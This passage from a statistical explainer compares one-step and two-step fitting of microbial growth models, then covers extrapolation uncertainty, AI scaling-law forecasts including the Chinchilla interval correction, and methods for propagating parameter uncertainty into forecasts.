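Martino's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Assessment and Validation of Predictive Microbial Growth Models* (2006), compared the methods on real data for *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that causes severe food poisoning. The data included 476 growth curves measured in laboratory broth with oxygen and 291 without, about 6,000 counts in all. The thesis used the equations behind the Pathogen Modeling Program, a US Department of Agriculture prediction tool that food companies use widely.

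The first fit used a Gompertz curve, an older S-shaped function, instead of the Baranyi curve. Its two free parameters were the time of fastest growth and the relative growth rate at that time. The second fit described the logarithm of each parameter with a 15-term quadratic formula in temperature, acidity, salt and nitrite, instead of the square-root line. The one-step analysis put the two quadratic formulas into the Gompertz curve and estimated all 30 coefficients from the counts.

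With oxygen, the typical prediction error was 0.95 log CFU/ml for one-step fitting and 1.35 for two-step fitting. CFU (colony-forming units) is the usual measure of living bacteria. The logarithm is to base 10, so these errors correspond to factors of about 9 and 22. Without oxygen, the errors were 1.21 and 1.62.

One-step fitting was almost certain to score better in this comparison because it fits its coefficients by minimizing the squared errors of the counts, and Martino scored both methods by the squared errors of those same counts. The two-step method minimized errors in the growth parameters instead.

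The fairer test used 174 counts from 23 experiments on foods such as pâté, pork, turkey and chicken salad. For each experiment, Martino divided each method's prediction error by its error on the broth data and called the ratio the Robustness Index. A value near 1 means the model predicts growth in the food about as well as it fits the broth data. The index was lower for one-step fitting in 65% of the experiments.

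This index puts the one-step method at a disadvantage, because dividing by its smaller broth error makes the ratio larger. Multiplying each index by the corresponding broth error recovers the prediction errors. Judged by those errors, one-step fitting was more accurate than two-step fitting in 17 of the 23 experiments, less accurate in five, and equally accurate in one. For cooked beef with gravy at 5 °C, its error was more than three times as large as that of two-step fitting.

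Two-step predictions were too high in over 70% of the experiments, compared with about half for one-step predictions. Food scientists call an overestimate of bacterial growth "fail-safe" because it leads to caution. However, the two-step model's bias was unintended, and the model still underestimated growth in several experiments. A company that wants a safety margin can add one of known size to the more accurate one-step model.

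The choice of terms in the equations also mattered. When Martino removed the terms that weren't statistically significant from the quadratic formulas, the overall error on meat and poultry fell from 1.78 to 1.40 log units. Repeated broth experiments with oxygen differed by only 0.26 log units, so most of even the 0.95 error must come from equations that fit poorly rather than from noise between repeats. Such errors tend to push neighbouring counts in the same direction, and a one-step standard error that treats every count as independent will then be too small.

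*Comparison of 1-step and 2-step methods of fitting microbiological models* (Jewell, 2012) reached a similar conclusion with three other data sets. One-step fits gave more precise coefficients and matched the data better, often substantially. They also gave better estimates of the lag and growth rate, even though two-step fitting estimates those first. The improvement was greatest in extreme conditions, where the line fitted in the second step has the least support from neighbouring points and slow or barely visible growth often makes the first-step fits poor.

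### When to believe the standard error of a growth rate

A two-step analysis can weight its points properly only if the first fits supply realistic standard errors. Rockaya and Baranyi tested whether fits of the Baranyi and Gompertz curves do so. They simulated 1,000 growth curves from each, with seven counts taken 12 hours apart, a true growth rate of 0.5 per hour and deliberately large noise. Only about three of the seven counts fell in the steep part of the curve, which determines the growth rate.

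With the Baranyi curve, the estimated rates and their relative errors had fairly symmetrical distributions, close to those from a straight-line regression, so the usual interval of two standard errors each way works reasonably well. The Gompertz estimates were more skewed. In 10 of the 1,000 fits, the estimated rate was more than double the true rate, because a single bad count in the steep part can distort the whole curve. The Baranyi fits had no such failures, even on data simulated from the Gompertz curve.

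An unweighted second fit gives each failed curve fit the same influence as a good estimate, so even a 1% failure rate can matter. With hundreds of Gompertz curves, as in Martino's analysis, a few failures are likely, and they may account for some of the two-step method's extra error. In a one-step fit, the curves from neighbouring conditions limit how far one bad count can shift the estimated growth rate.

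An estimate can also be biased when its standard error looks acceptable. The ceiling term in the Baranyi curve is correct only if y is a natural logarithm, but microbiologists often use base-10 logarithms. Rockaya and Baranyi fitted a published curve both ways and converted the results to the same units. The natural-log fit gave a growth rate of 0.442 per hour with a standard error of 0.070, and the base-10 fit gave 0.542 with a standard error of 0.094. The discrepancy can't be detected from either standard error. They found that the discrepancy is generally below 5% when the steep part of the curve has many counts, but can reach 20% to 50% when it has few and the starting count isn't very low.

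The effect on the second fit depends on which curves have the problem. If every growth rate is 23% too high, as in this example, b comes out 11% too high and Tₘᵢₙ doesn't change. If only the sparsely sampled curves are affected, and they come mostly from one end of the temperature range, the line tilts and Tₘᵢₙ changes too.

### The case for keeping two steps

*Parameter estimations in predictive microbiology* requires a logarithmic transformation of the growth rate and a strict protocol for a valid two-step fit. The transformation depends on the protocol, as a simple case shows. In purely exponential growth, the standard error of the rate depends on the noise in the logarithmic counts and on the sampling times. Suppose a laboratory follows the bacteria through the same total increase at every temperature, with the same number of samples. Where growth is four times as fast, the samples span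 a quarter of the time, so the standard error of the rate is four times as large. The relative error is therefore constant, so taking logarithms of the rates equalizes their errors.

If the laboratory instead sampled at the same hours at every temperature, and growth stayed exponential throughout, the untransformed rates would have equal errors, and taking logarithms would make the errors unequal. No single transformation suits a data set that mixes the two protocols, such as one assembled from several publications.

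The square root in the Ratkowsky equation makes the relation straight, which is a separate matter from equalizing the errors. Researchers can keep the equation and still fit it on a logarithmic scale:

ln μₘₐₓ = 2 ln b + 2 ln(T − Tₘᵢₙ)

For the mushroom data, this changes Tₘᵢₙ by less than a degree, which is very small compared with its confidence interval. Even so, *Parameter estimations in predictive microbiology* reports more accurate parameters and better confidence intervals with one-step fitting.

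The two methods can perform equally well when the first curve is simple. Martino cites work by Claeys and colleagues (2001) on several compounds that form in heated food. They assumed each compound accumulates at a constant rate, so the first fit was a straight line. Neither method was clearly better in that work.

Two-step fitting can also help with one-step fitting. A computer fits a nonlinear model by starting from guessed parameters and improving them repeatedly. Tarlak, Şimşek and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation Predictive Microbiology*, warn that when a model has many parameters, this search can stop at a local minimum, where the fit is better than at nearby parameter values but not the best overall. They add that one-step fits need more computing power and are very sensitive to small changes in the data. Jewell recommends using a two-step fit for early visual checks and to find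 starting values, and a one-step fit for any quantitative result.

Garre and colleagues recommend the same order, so that researchers can check the second curve before the final fit. But Jewell found cases in which one-step fits exposed an unsuitable equation and two-step fits did not. This can happen because researchers can tell only from the raw counts whether a small error in a rate matters for the prediction.

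### Choosing the second curve

The two methods can even lead to different choices of the best second curve. In *Mathematical Models for Prediction of Temperature Effects on Kinetic Parameters*, Gil, Miller and colleagues studied how heat kills *Listeria innocua*, a harmless relative of the dangerous species. They had three survival curves at each of six temperatures between 52.5 and 65 °C. Each first fit gave a maximum killing rate and a "shoulder", the delay before the bacteria start to die quickly.

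In the two-step analysis, Gil and colleagues compared five equations for the killing rate and eight for the shoulder. Peleg's logistic-type equation was best for the rate, and the Arrhenius equation was best for the shoulder. Both fitted the first-step estimates closely, with adjusted R² values of 0.99 and 0.96. But when the researchers put the two equations back into the survival curve, the predictions were far from the measured counts.

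The second fit covered killing rates from about 0.05 per minute at 52.5 °C to about 2.3 at 65 °C. A rate of 1 means a tenfold reduction in bacteria every minute. The fitted Peleg equation gives about 0.01 at 52.5 °C, which is about 0.04 too low. An error of that size barely affects a least-squares fit whose largest values exceed 2. But treatments at lower temperatures last much longer, and after 100 minutes the same error makes the predicted number of surviving bacteria about 10,000 times too high.

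The shoulder estimates had the opposite problem, because the worst ones came from the hottest experiments. At 65 °C, the three estimates were 0.01, 0.09 and 0.27 minutes, and each was smaller than its 95% margin. The second fit used them without weights.

Gil and colleagues then fitted all 40 combinations of equations in one step. The best combination used the Arrhenius equation for the killing rate and a square-root equation for the shoulder. The combination they had chosen from the two-step analysis did noticeably worse. One-step fitting also improved precision, weakening the correlation between the errors in the two Arrhenius parameters from −0.97 to −0.44.

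The one-step fit's residuals came in runs above and below the curve at every temperature, so the equations were missing part of the pattern and the narrow confidence intervals probably understated the uncertainty. The fit also gave a poor estimate of the surviving population at the end of treatment. The two methods used the same equations and data, but their 90% confidence regions didn't overlap, so at least one region must have missed the true parameters.

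## How uncertainty grows with the distance of extrapolation

A fitted line is most precise in the middle of its data and less precise further out on either side. An error in the slope has no effect at the average x-value of the data, but its effect grows in proportion to the distance from there. Most forecasts extend the line well past the last data point, so the slope is usually the largest source of error.

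### The variance of a fitted line

An ordinary least-squares line always passes through the average point (x̄, ȳ), so its value at any x* is

ŷ(x*) = ȳ + b̂(x* − x̄)

This expression contains two estimates. If the n points have independent errors of variance σ² (the sum of τ² and s² in the earlier notation), ȳ has variance σ²/n and b̂ has variance σ²/Sxx. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their contributions simply add up:

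variance of the trend at x* = σ²(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

The first term is the same at every x. The second is zero at x̄ and quadruples each time the distance from x̄ doubles. The standard error therefore grows in proportion to that distance when x is far from the data.

A single future observation also deviates from the line by an amount of its own, which adds another σ²:

variance for a new observation = σ²(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

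The first formula gives a confidence interval for the trend, and the second gives a prediction interval.

In the seven-model example, σ is 0.59 doublings, x̄ is 1.5 years and Sxx is 7. With the multiplier of 2.57 for seven points, the formulas give these results:

| Date | Standard error of the trend (doublings) | 95% range for the trend, each way | 95% range for a newly measured horizon, each way |
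|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data | 0.22 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 3.1 |
| Newest model | 0.40 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 3.6 |
| One year later | 0.60 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 4.5 |
| Three years later | 1.03 | factor of 6.3 | factor of 8.3 |

The extra σ² matters most near the data. On the logarithmic scale, the prediction interval is almost three times as wide as the confidence interval at the middle of the data. Three years after the newest model, it is only 15% wider, because most of the uncertainty by then is about the trend itself.

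The standard error of a forecast also depends on how long a period the data cover. If the seven models covered six years instead of three, the standard error three years after the newest model would be 0.71 instead of 1.03. Doubling the number of models within the original three years would reduce it only to 0.78. However, the older data help only if the trend was the same in the earlier years.

The formula does not account for shared error. In the earlier example, the tilt reaches one doubling at the newest model and two doublings three years later. The forecast is then four times too high, but the formula still gives an uncertainty of about a factor of 6 in either direction.

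### Leverage

The forecast is also a weighted sum of the data. Lourie and colleagues derive the weight of each point, which they call its leverage:

hᵢ(x*) = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx

An error of size ε in point i moves the forecast by hᵢ(x*) × ε. Multiplying σ² by the sum of the squared weights gives the variance formula again.

In the forecast for three years after the newest of the seven models, that model has a weight of 1.11, the middle one 0.14 and the oldest −0.82. If the newest model's horizon is one doubling too high, the forecast is 1.11 doublings too high. The same error in the oldest model makes the forecast 0.82 doublings too low, because raising the start of the fitted line flattens it.

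Lourie and colleagues derived the weights to study scaling laws, which predict the loss of a large AI model from the losses of small ones. They fitted laws to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and tested them on models with up to 268 million, three doublings beyond the largest in the fit. The four fitted sizes are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so for a prediction at 268 million parameters the formula gives the largest a weight of 1.6 and the smallest a weight of −1.1. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's loss 1% too high, the predicted loss is 1.1% too low, which is too optimistic.

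Lourie and colleagues suggest dividing the tuning effort among models according to their leverage and the compute each trial takes. Small models should get many trials because each trial takes little compute and the models are at one end of the line. A larger error is acceptable for a model near the middle. They give a formula for the division but have not yet tried it in an experiment.

### Errors in an exponent

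Forecasters often fit a line to the logarithms of their data and then convert the forecast back to the original units. An exponential trend has the form h₀ × 2^(bt), where t is time, so an error of δ in the slope b multiplies the forecast by 2^(δt). The slope fitted to the seven models has a standard error of 0.22 doublings a year. A forecast for three years after the newest model is 4.5 years from the middle of the data, so an error of one standard error in the slope doubles or halves it.

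The resulting range is lopsided in the original units. If the trend value for the newest model is one hour, nine more doublings take it to 512 hours. The 95% range runs from about 81 to 3,200 hours, so it extends about 430 hours below the estimate and 2,700 above it.

A power law, y = Ax^k, has the same property, with the logarithm of x in place of time. An error of δ in the exponent k multiplies the forecast by (x/x₀)^δ, where x₀ is a typical value of x in the data. An exponent that is 0.05 too high raises the forecast by 12% at ten times x₀ and by 41% at a thousand times x₀.

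### When the trend reaches a threshold

Forecasters often want a date instead of a value. Suppose a threshold is ten doublings above the trend's value at the newest of the seven models. At three doublings a year, the trend takes 3.3 years to reach it. The slope's 95% range of 2.4 to 3.6 doublings a year gives 2.8 to 4.1 years. This range extends further on the late side because the time is ten doublings divided by the slope.

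That range treats the height of the line at the newest model as known. Fieller's method, named after the statistician E. C. Fieller, includes the uncertainty in both height and slope. It takes each possible date in turn, calculates the trend's confidence interval for that date, and keeps the date if the interval contains the threshold. On a chart, this means drawing a horizontal line at the threshold and noting where it enters and leaves the confidence band. In symbols, the method keeps every x* for which

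(c − ŷ(x*))² ≤ t²σ²(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here c is the threshold, t is the multiplier (2.57 for seven points), and σ² is the estimate from the residuals. Solving this quadratic inequality gives a range of 2.5 to 4.5 years.

The lopsided confidence interval for Tₘᵢₙ in the mushroom data also comes from Fieller's method, with zero growth as the threshold.

The range has no upper end when the slope's confidence interval includes zero, because a trend that may be flat may never reach the threshold. Suppose the seven models had improved by only half a doubling a year, with the same errors. The slope's 95% range would run from −0.07 to 1.07. The best estimate for ten more doublings would be 20 years, and Fieller's range would start at 8.5 years and continue forever. It would also include dates more than 140 years before the first model, since a falling trend would have been above the threshold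 in the distant past. A forecaster can ignore those dates but not the missing upper end, because the data are consistent with a trend that never reaches the threshold.

Fieller's method misses the same errors as the variance formula. With the one-doubling tilt, the fitted line reaches the threshold after 2.7 years instead of 3.3, about eight months too early. The method also estimates when the trend reaches the threshold, and the first model to pass it may do so slightly sooner. A model 0.3 doublings above this trend is about five weeks ahead of it.

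### Two small reactors and a large one

Industrial microbiologists extrapolate over volume when they use microbial growth in small tanks to try to predict growth in a production tank, where mixing and oxygen supply are harder to maintain. The preprint *Data-Efficient Hybrid Parameter Scaling for Accurate Microbial Bioreactor Scale-Up* tests this for microbes that produce lipase, a fat-splitting enzyme, using published growth curves from tanks of 10 litres, 100 litres, 4 cubic metres and 100 cubic metres.

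The researchers first fitted S-shaped curves to the growth data. They then related each growth parameter to volume with both a power law and a logarithmic curve, using only the 10- and 100-litre tanks. They extended both relations to 100 cubic metres, a thousand times the volume of the larger tank. The two relations systematically overshot and undershot.

A line fitted to two points has zero residuals and no degrees of freedom left, so the data contain no information about σ and the variance formula can't be evaluated. The forecast is still uncertain, because an error in either point is multiplied by that point's weight. On a logarithmic scale of volume, a forecast for 100 cubic metres gives the 100-litre tank a weight of 4 and the 10-litre tank a weight of −3. If each tank's parameter has an independent standard error of 10%, the forecast's standard error is about five times as large on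 the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.6 in either direction.

Two points are also too few to choose between curves. If a growth rate fell from 0.5 per hour in the 10-litre tank to 0.4 in the 100-litre tank, a power law and a logarithmic curve would both fit the data exactly, but at 100 cubic metres the power law would predict 0.20 per hour and the logarithmic curve would predict 0.10.

The researchers took a weighted average of the two predictions, choosing the weight to match the 4-cubic-metre tank. This reduced the typical error at 100 cubic metres by more than 60% compared with either relation alone. But part of the improvement may come simply from using the third tank, which is much closer in size to the target. A fairer comparison would refit the power law and the logarithmic curve to all three smaller tanks. The test also covers only one industrial data set, so it can't show how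 often the same weighting would work elsewhere.

### Scaling laws and the uncertain floor

Scaling laws for AI models add another unknown. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the predicted loss of a training run as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation used in training. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. The amplitude A and the exponent α describe how the loss above the floor shrinks as C grows.

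If the floor is known, the logarithm of the excess loss is linear in the logarithm of C, and the variance formula applies directly. Zhao and Ren illustrate this with made-up pilot runs and a 90% band that widens with distance. They hold the floor fixed when computing the band, and explain that estimating it adds uncertainty coupled to the amplitude and the exponent.

The coupling arises because a lower floor and a slower decline can produce nearly the same losses over a limited range. For example, the curves 2.0 + x^(−0.3) and 1.9 + 1.1x^(−0.248), where x is computation relative to the smallest run, differ by less than 1% between x = 1 and x = 100. At x = 10,000, the first curve predicts a loss of 2.06, which the second reaches with less than a quarter of that computation. The second curve falls to 2.0 at about x = 16,000 but the first never does, so a forecaster who can't tell them apart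 can't put an upper limit on the computation needed to reach that loss.

Lourie and colleagues found this problem in real training runs. They independently fitted several scaling laws, each to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The laws agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. At large enough scales, comparing two designs by their scaling laws amounts to comparing their estimated floors, so Lourie and colleagues warn against simply choosing the design with the lowest predicted final loss.

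Their own case study shows how much can depend on the floor. They compared two positions for the normalization layers, which keep the values inside a neural network in a stable range. "Pre-norm" places them before each main processing step and "post-norm" places them after it. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than any they had tested when each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both had to share one. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better at the sizes they tested and partly because it was easier to tune.

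Researchers can extend the variance formula to curves such as these. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) gives the version used for its 95% intervals:

variance of the forecast = Jᵀ × Cov(θ̂) × J

J lists the change in the forecast per unit change in each parameter, and Cov(θ̂) holds the variances and covariances of the fitted parameters. For a straight line, the formula reduces to the earlier one. For a curve, it treats the forecast as linear in the parameters, which is reasonable when the parameter errors are small but can fail when the floor is poorly known.

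### The Chinchilla intervals

A well-known scaling law had intervals that were far too narrow even within this framework. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance between model size and training data. Developers know the result as the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team then trained:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and E is the floor. According to this law, the best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a.

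Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked this result in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The original losses were not public, so they reconstructed 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They set aside five outliers, refitted the law, and repeated the fit on 4,000 random resamples of the runs to measure the uncertainty. They estimated *a* at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

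The corresponding 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the published precision would have required about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000 in total. The published interval was also in the wrong place, more than three of the new standard errors below the new estimate.

One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. The team's software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. This happened on every resample, so the parameters hardly moved from their starting values. The resampled estimates were therefore nearly identical, which made them look far more precise than they were.

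A later check supports the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes software that read 115 runs from the coordinates stored in another of the original charts. Refitting these runs gave an interval about 0.045 wide. Starting each resample's fit from the solution for the full data, instead of fitting each one independently, reproduced the narrow interval.

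The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 after the fit, without refitting B. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this inflates the data term, B/D^β, by about 13% for a typical data set of 100 billion tokens. Refitting B with β fixed at 0.28 would have offset most of that increase.

The corrected fit supports the Chinchilla paper's main recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the paper's other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself. The uncorrected fit implied about 70. But even the corrected fit gives little guidance far beyond its data. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the best model could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

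Much of this range comes from the exponent a. The best number of tokens per parameter grows as C^(1 − 2a), where C is computation, so changing a by one standard error changes this ratio by 9% for every tenfold increase in computation. The change compounds to 64% over six tenfold increases.

### Curves that fit almost equally well

The ambiguity remains even when the optimizer runs to completion. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for all the curves that match a set of training runs nearly as well as the best one. On synthetic data, they found two curves whose fitting errors were within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the training range, the two curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

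They also examined four real sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, they looked for curves that matched the runs at least as well as the one from the standard fitting procedure. The most extreme of these curves gave estimates of the necessary computation that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from poor optimization. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, so a better search would have excluded some of the alternatives.

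These ranges are not confidence intervals, because Mlodozeniec and Frei did not model the random variation between training runs. A tolerance of 1% is strict. In an ordinary least-squares fit with 30 runs and three parameters, the usual 95% interval for a single prediction includes curves whose squared error is about 16% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a different measure of error, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that accounting for random variation would include even more curves.

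Their search also assumes that the equation has the right form. *Skaling* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fitted several laws to low-compute training runs and used them to predict the results of 112 high-compute runs. A law in which the effects of model size and data interact had an average error of 0.60%. The Chinchilla form, which adds the two effects, had an error 3.9 times as large. A standard error calculated by assuming the Chinchilla form would not include that difference.

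Long extrapolations can still succeed. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of a series of openly released models, reports that the developers registered a forecast before training their largest model. The forecast predicted the final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computation than the training run.

A small percentage error in loss can correspond to a large error in computation, because most of the loss is a floor that more computation cannot reduce. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, a 1% error at a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in computation. A 0.2% error corresponds to about 13%, so the Delphi forecast looks accurate in both loss and computation. But the Delphi runs are also one of the four real sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found such divergent curves. The data could therefore have fit a wide range of curves in advance, even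 though this one forecast, reported by its own developers, was accurate.

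## Methods for carrying uncertainty through to the forecast

The variance formula for a fitted line works only when the forecast is linear in the parameters. Many forecasts are nonlinear, such as those of a waiting time or of bacterial growth in food whose temperature keeps changing. Six general methods handle such cases. Linear approximation, Monte Carlo draws, the sigma point method and polynomial chaos expansion start from fitted parameters and their covariance. The bootstrap and one-step Bayesian fitting start from the raw data. The choice of method often matters less than whether the inputs include the correlations between parameters and the scatter between groups.

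### Linear approximation

The inputs are the best estimates of the parameters, their covariance matrix V, and a model that turns parameters into a forecast. In the procedure that Akkermans and colleagues follow in their tutorial, the analyst runs the model at the best estimates, then twice more for each parameter, once with it slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered. The differences give the sensitivities J for the variance formula already given for scaling laws, here with J written as a row:

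J × V × Jᵀ

With v parameters, this takes 2v + 1 runs of the model.

In the seven-model example, the trend has a slope of three doublings a year, so ten more doublings take 10/3 = 3.33 years. Near that slope, the wait shortens at a rate of 1.11 years per extra doubling a year. Multiplying that rate by the slope's standard error, 0.22, gives a standard error of 0.24 years for the wait, if the slope is the only uncertain quantity.

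Linear approximation fails when the forecast is a sharply curved function of the parameters within their plausible range. If the trend were only half a doubling a year, Fieller's method would give a range that starts at 8.5 years and has no upper end. Linear approximation, including the uncertainty in the line's height, would give 20 ± 25 years. That range starts five years before the release of the newest model and ends at 45 years, when it should have no upper end.

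### Monte Carlo draws

In the Monte Carlo method, the analyst draws a random set of parameters from their joint distribution, runs the model, records the forecast, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recorded forecasts forms the 95% range. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, describes the method for any number of inputs and a single output. Akkermans and colleagues consider it the most accurate of the four methods that start from fitted parameters, because it doesn't simplify the model or require normal distributions.

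Simulation needs many draws to estimate the forecast range precisely. With 500 draws from a roughly normal forecast, each end of the 95% range has a random error of about 12% of the forecast's standard deviation. With 10,000 draws, the error is under 3%.

Seven points leave five degrees of freedom, so the slopes should be drawn from a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. In the slow-trend example, about 4% of the drawn slopes are then negative. Those trends never reach the threshold, so the 95% range has no upper end, as with Fieller's method. With normal draws, only about 1% of the slopes would be negative, and the range would have a finite upper end of more than a century. With either distribution, the forecaster should keep the draws that never reach the threshold and report their share.

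### Why the draws must be correlated

Suppose a forecaster describes the seven-model trend by its slope and its height at "year zero", and wants the trend three years after the newest model. Year zero is an arbitrary choice that shouldn't affect the answer. It does if the forecaster draws the height and slope independently:

| Year zero | Standard error, joint draws (doublings) | Standard error, independent draws (doublings) |
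|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Middle of the data | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Newest model | 1.03 | 0.78 |

A fitted line that is too steep tends to be too low at the oldest model and too high at the newest. If year zero is set at the oldest model, the errors in the line's height at year zero and its slope partly cancel in the forecast. Drawing height and slope independently removes this cancellation, which widens the 95% range from a factor of 6.3 each way with joint draws to a factor of 12. If year zero is set at the newest model, the two errors add up instead, and independent draws make the range too narrow, at a factor of 4.

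Ignoring the correlation between parameters can cause a larger error in real fits. In *Describing Uncertainty in Salmonella Thermal Inactivation Using Bayesian Statistical Modeling*, the rate at which heat kills the bacteria is b × exp(cT), where T is the temperature. The relative standard errors are 19.41% for b and 1.42% for c, and their correlation is −0.984. At 70 °C, in the middle of the data, linear approximation gives the killing rate a standard error of about 3.5% with the correlation and 28% without it. If the best estimate of a treatment time were 10 minutes, the 95% range would be 9.3 to 10.7 minutes with the correlation and 5.8 to 17 minutes without it.

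Software can make it easy to overlook correlations between fitted parameters. The R function *predict_growth_uncertainty*, part of a package for modelling microbial growth, draws parameters from a multivariate normal distribution and treats them as uncorrelated unless the user supplies a correlation matrix.

### Sigma points and polynomial chaos

The sigma point method replaces random draws with 2v + 1 chosen points, where v is the number of uncertain parameters. In the ten-doublings example, with only the slope uncertain, the points are the best estimate, 3, and the slopes √3 standard errors below and above it, 2.62 and 3.38. The corresponding waits are 3.33, 3.82 and 2.96 years. Weighting the central wait by 2/3 and the others by 1/6 each gives a mean of 3.35 years and a standard deviation of 0.25 years. With several parameters, the analyst shifts them together along the rows of a matrix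 square root of 3V, where V is their covariance matrix, so the points reflect the correlations.

The output is a mean and a variance, so an interval built from them is symmetric even when the true range is lopsided. The central weight for v parameters is (3 − v)/3, which is negative when there are more than three, and this can make the computed variance negative. For example, the sum of the squares of 13 independent standard normal variables has a variance of 26, but the formula gives −130. Most forecasts are far less curved than this sum, but a negative or surprisingly small variance is a reason to check the result with Monte Carlo draws.

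Polynomial chaos expansion approximates the model by a sum of polynomials in the uncertain inputs:

y(x) ≈ a₀Φ₀(x) + a₁Φ₁(x) + a₂Φ₂(x) + …

The analyst chooses polynomials Φ that are uncorrelated under the distribution of the inputs, then runs the model at a few points to find the coefficients. The mean of the forecast is a₀, and its variance is the sum of the squares of the other coefficients. For the wait of ten doublings, a first-order expansion needs two runs, with the slope set one standard error above and below its best estimate. The runs give waits of 3.11 and 3.60 years. Their average, 3.35, is the mean, and half their difference, 0.25, is the standard deviation.

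A first-order expansion with 13 inputs needs 14 coefficients, a second-order expansion needs 105, and a third-order expansion needs 560. The standard version also assumes independent inputs, so the analyst must first convert correlated parameters into uncorrelated combinations.

### Bacteria in the cold chain

Akkermans and colleagues tested these four methods on a hypothetical microbe. They simulated growth curves at eight temperatures from 10 to 45 °C, with eight evenly spaced samples per curve. They added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.28 to the natural logarithm of each count, so a typical count was off by about a third. The second curve had four parameters: the minimum, optimum and maximum temperatures for growth, and the growth rate at the optimum.

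Akkermans and colleagues first compared one-step and two-step fitting over 5,000 simulated experiments. Both methods gave parameters that were right on average, and the true spread of the predicted doubling times was almost identical. The parameters varied slightly more with one-step fitting. In simulations by Garre and colleagues, by contrast, one-step estimates were much more precise. Akkermans and colleagues suggest that the intermediate step did little harm in their case because their first fits were already accurate enough.

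Linear approximation after a one-step fit gave confidence bounds that were close to the true spread and varied little between experiments. After a two-step fit, the bounds were erratic and, on average, much too wide. Akkermans and colleagues attribute this to information lost between the steps.

Two features of the second fit probably explain much of the loss. With eight growth rates and four parameters, the fit has only four degrees of freedom. The multiplier for a 95% interval is therefore 2.8 instead of about 2, and the estimated scatter can easily be half or one and a half times its true value. The fit also weighted all growth rates equally, although those at warm temperatures have larger absolute errors. This makes the slow growth rates, which determine the longest doubling times, look too uncertain. Fitting the logarithms of the rates could reduce this second problem.

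The propagation test covered five stages of refrigerated storage and transport for a food product. The product was a 10 cm cube wrapped in 1 mm of polyethylene, so its temperature changed gradually between stages. The test had 13 uncertain inputs, made up of nine quantities describing the temperatures and durations and the four growth parameters.

| Method | Model runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 27 | Accurate except for a false peak near 104 hours |
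| Sigma point | 27 | Stable throughout |
| Monte Carlo | 27 | Erratic; over 500 runs needed to match the sigma point method |
| First-order polynomial chaos | 14 | Close to the sigma point result |

The false peak came from extrapolating local sensitivities, including those to the durations of the stages and the temperature on the customer's trip home. Suppose, for example, that the trip takes half an hour, and that the log count of bacteria rises by 0.4 per hour during it but hardly rises in the cold storage before it. Midway through the trip, the local slope implies that leaving an hour earlier adds 0.4 to the log count. If the departure time has a standard deviation of five hours, linear approximation gives an uncertainty of 2 log units, but the whole trip can add only 0.2.

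Akkermans and colleagues prefer the sigma point method because it needs little computation, is stable and is easy to program. They rate polynomial chaos as equally useful when a software package already includes it, but found it by far the hardest to implement. Monte Carlo is simple but needs many runs. They consider linear approximation unreliable.

This ranking makes sense for slow models. If one run takes an hour, 27 runs take about a day and 500 take three weeks. A trend line takes a tiny fraction of a second to evaluate, so a forecaster can run 10,000 Monte Carlo draws and get the lopsided range that a mean and variance can't describe. The comparison also favored methods whose bounds varied little between simulated experiments, but such bounds don't necessarily contain the true value 95% of the time.

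### The bootstrap and its levels

To bootstrap a two-step forecast, the analyst resamples the raw data with replacement, repeats both fits, extrapolates the new second curve, and records the forecast. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the forecasts gives the uncertainty range. Each round produces its own set of parameters, so the analyst doesn't have to supply their covariance. Repeating every fit takes more computation, though, and a failing optimizer can ruin the result, as happened with the Chinchilla intervals. Resampling also doesn't remove bias in the first fits, which requires a separate correction such as SIMEX. This method adds known amounts of extra noise and extrapolates the estimates back to zero noise.

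The hardest decision is what to resample. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an AI agent that attempted each of 20 tasks 20 times, with a different chance of success on each task. The standard error of the average success rate was 0.025 when they treated the 400 attempts as independent, but 0.073 when they treated the tasks as a sample from a larger population. In their set-up, unlimited attempts at the same tasks would lower the theoretical standard error only from 0.068 to 0.065, while doubling the number of tasks would lower it to 0.048.

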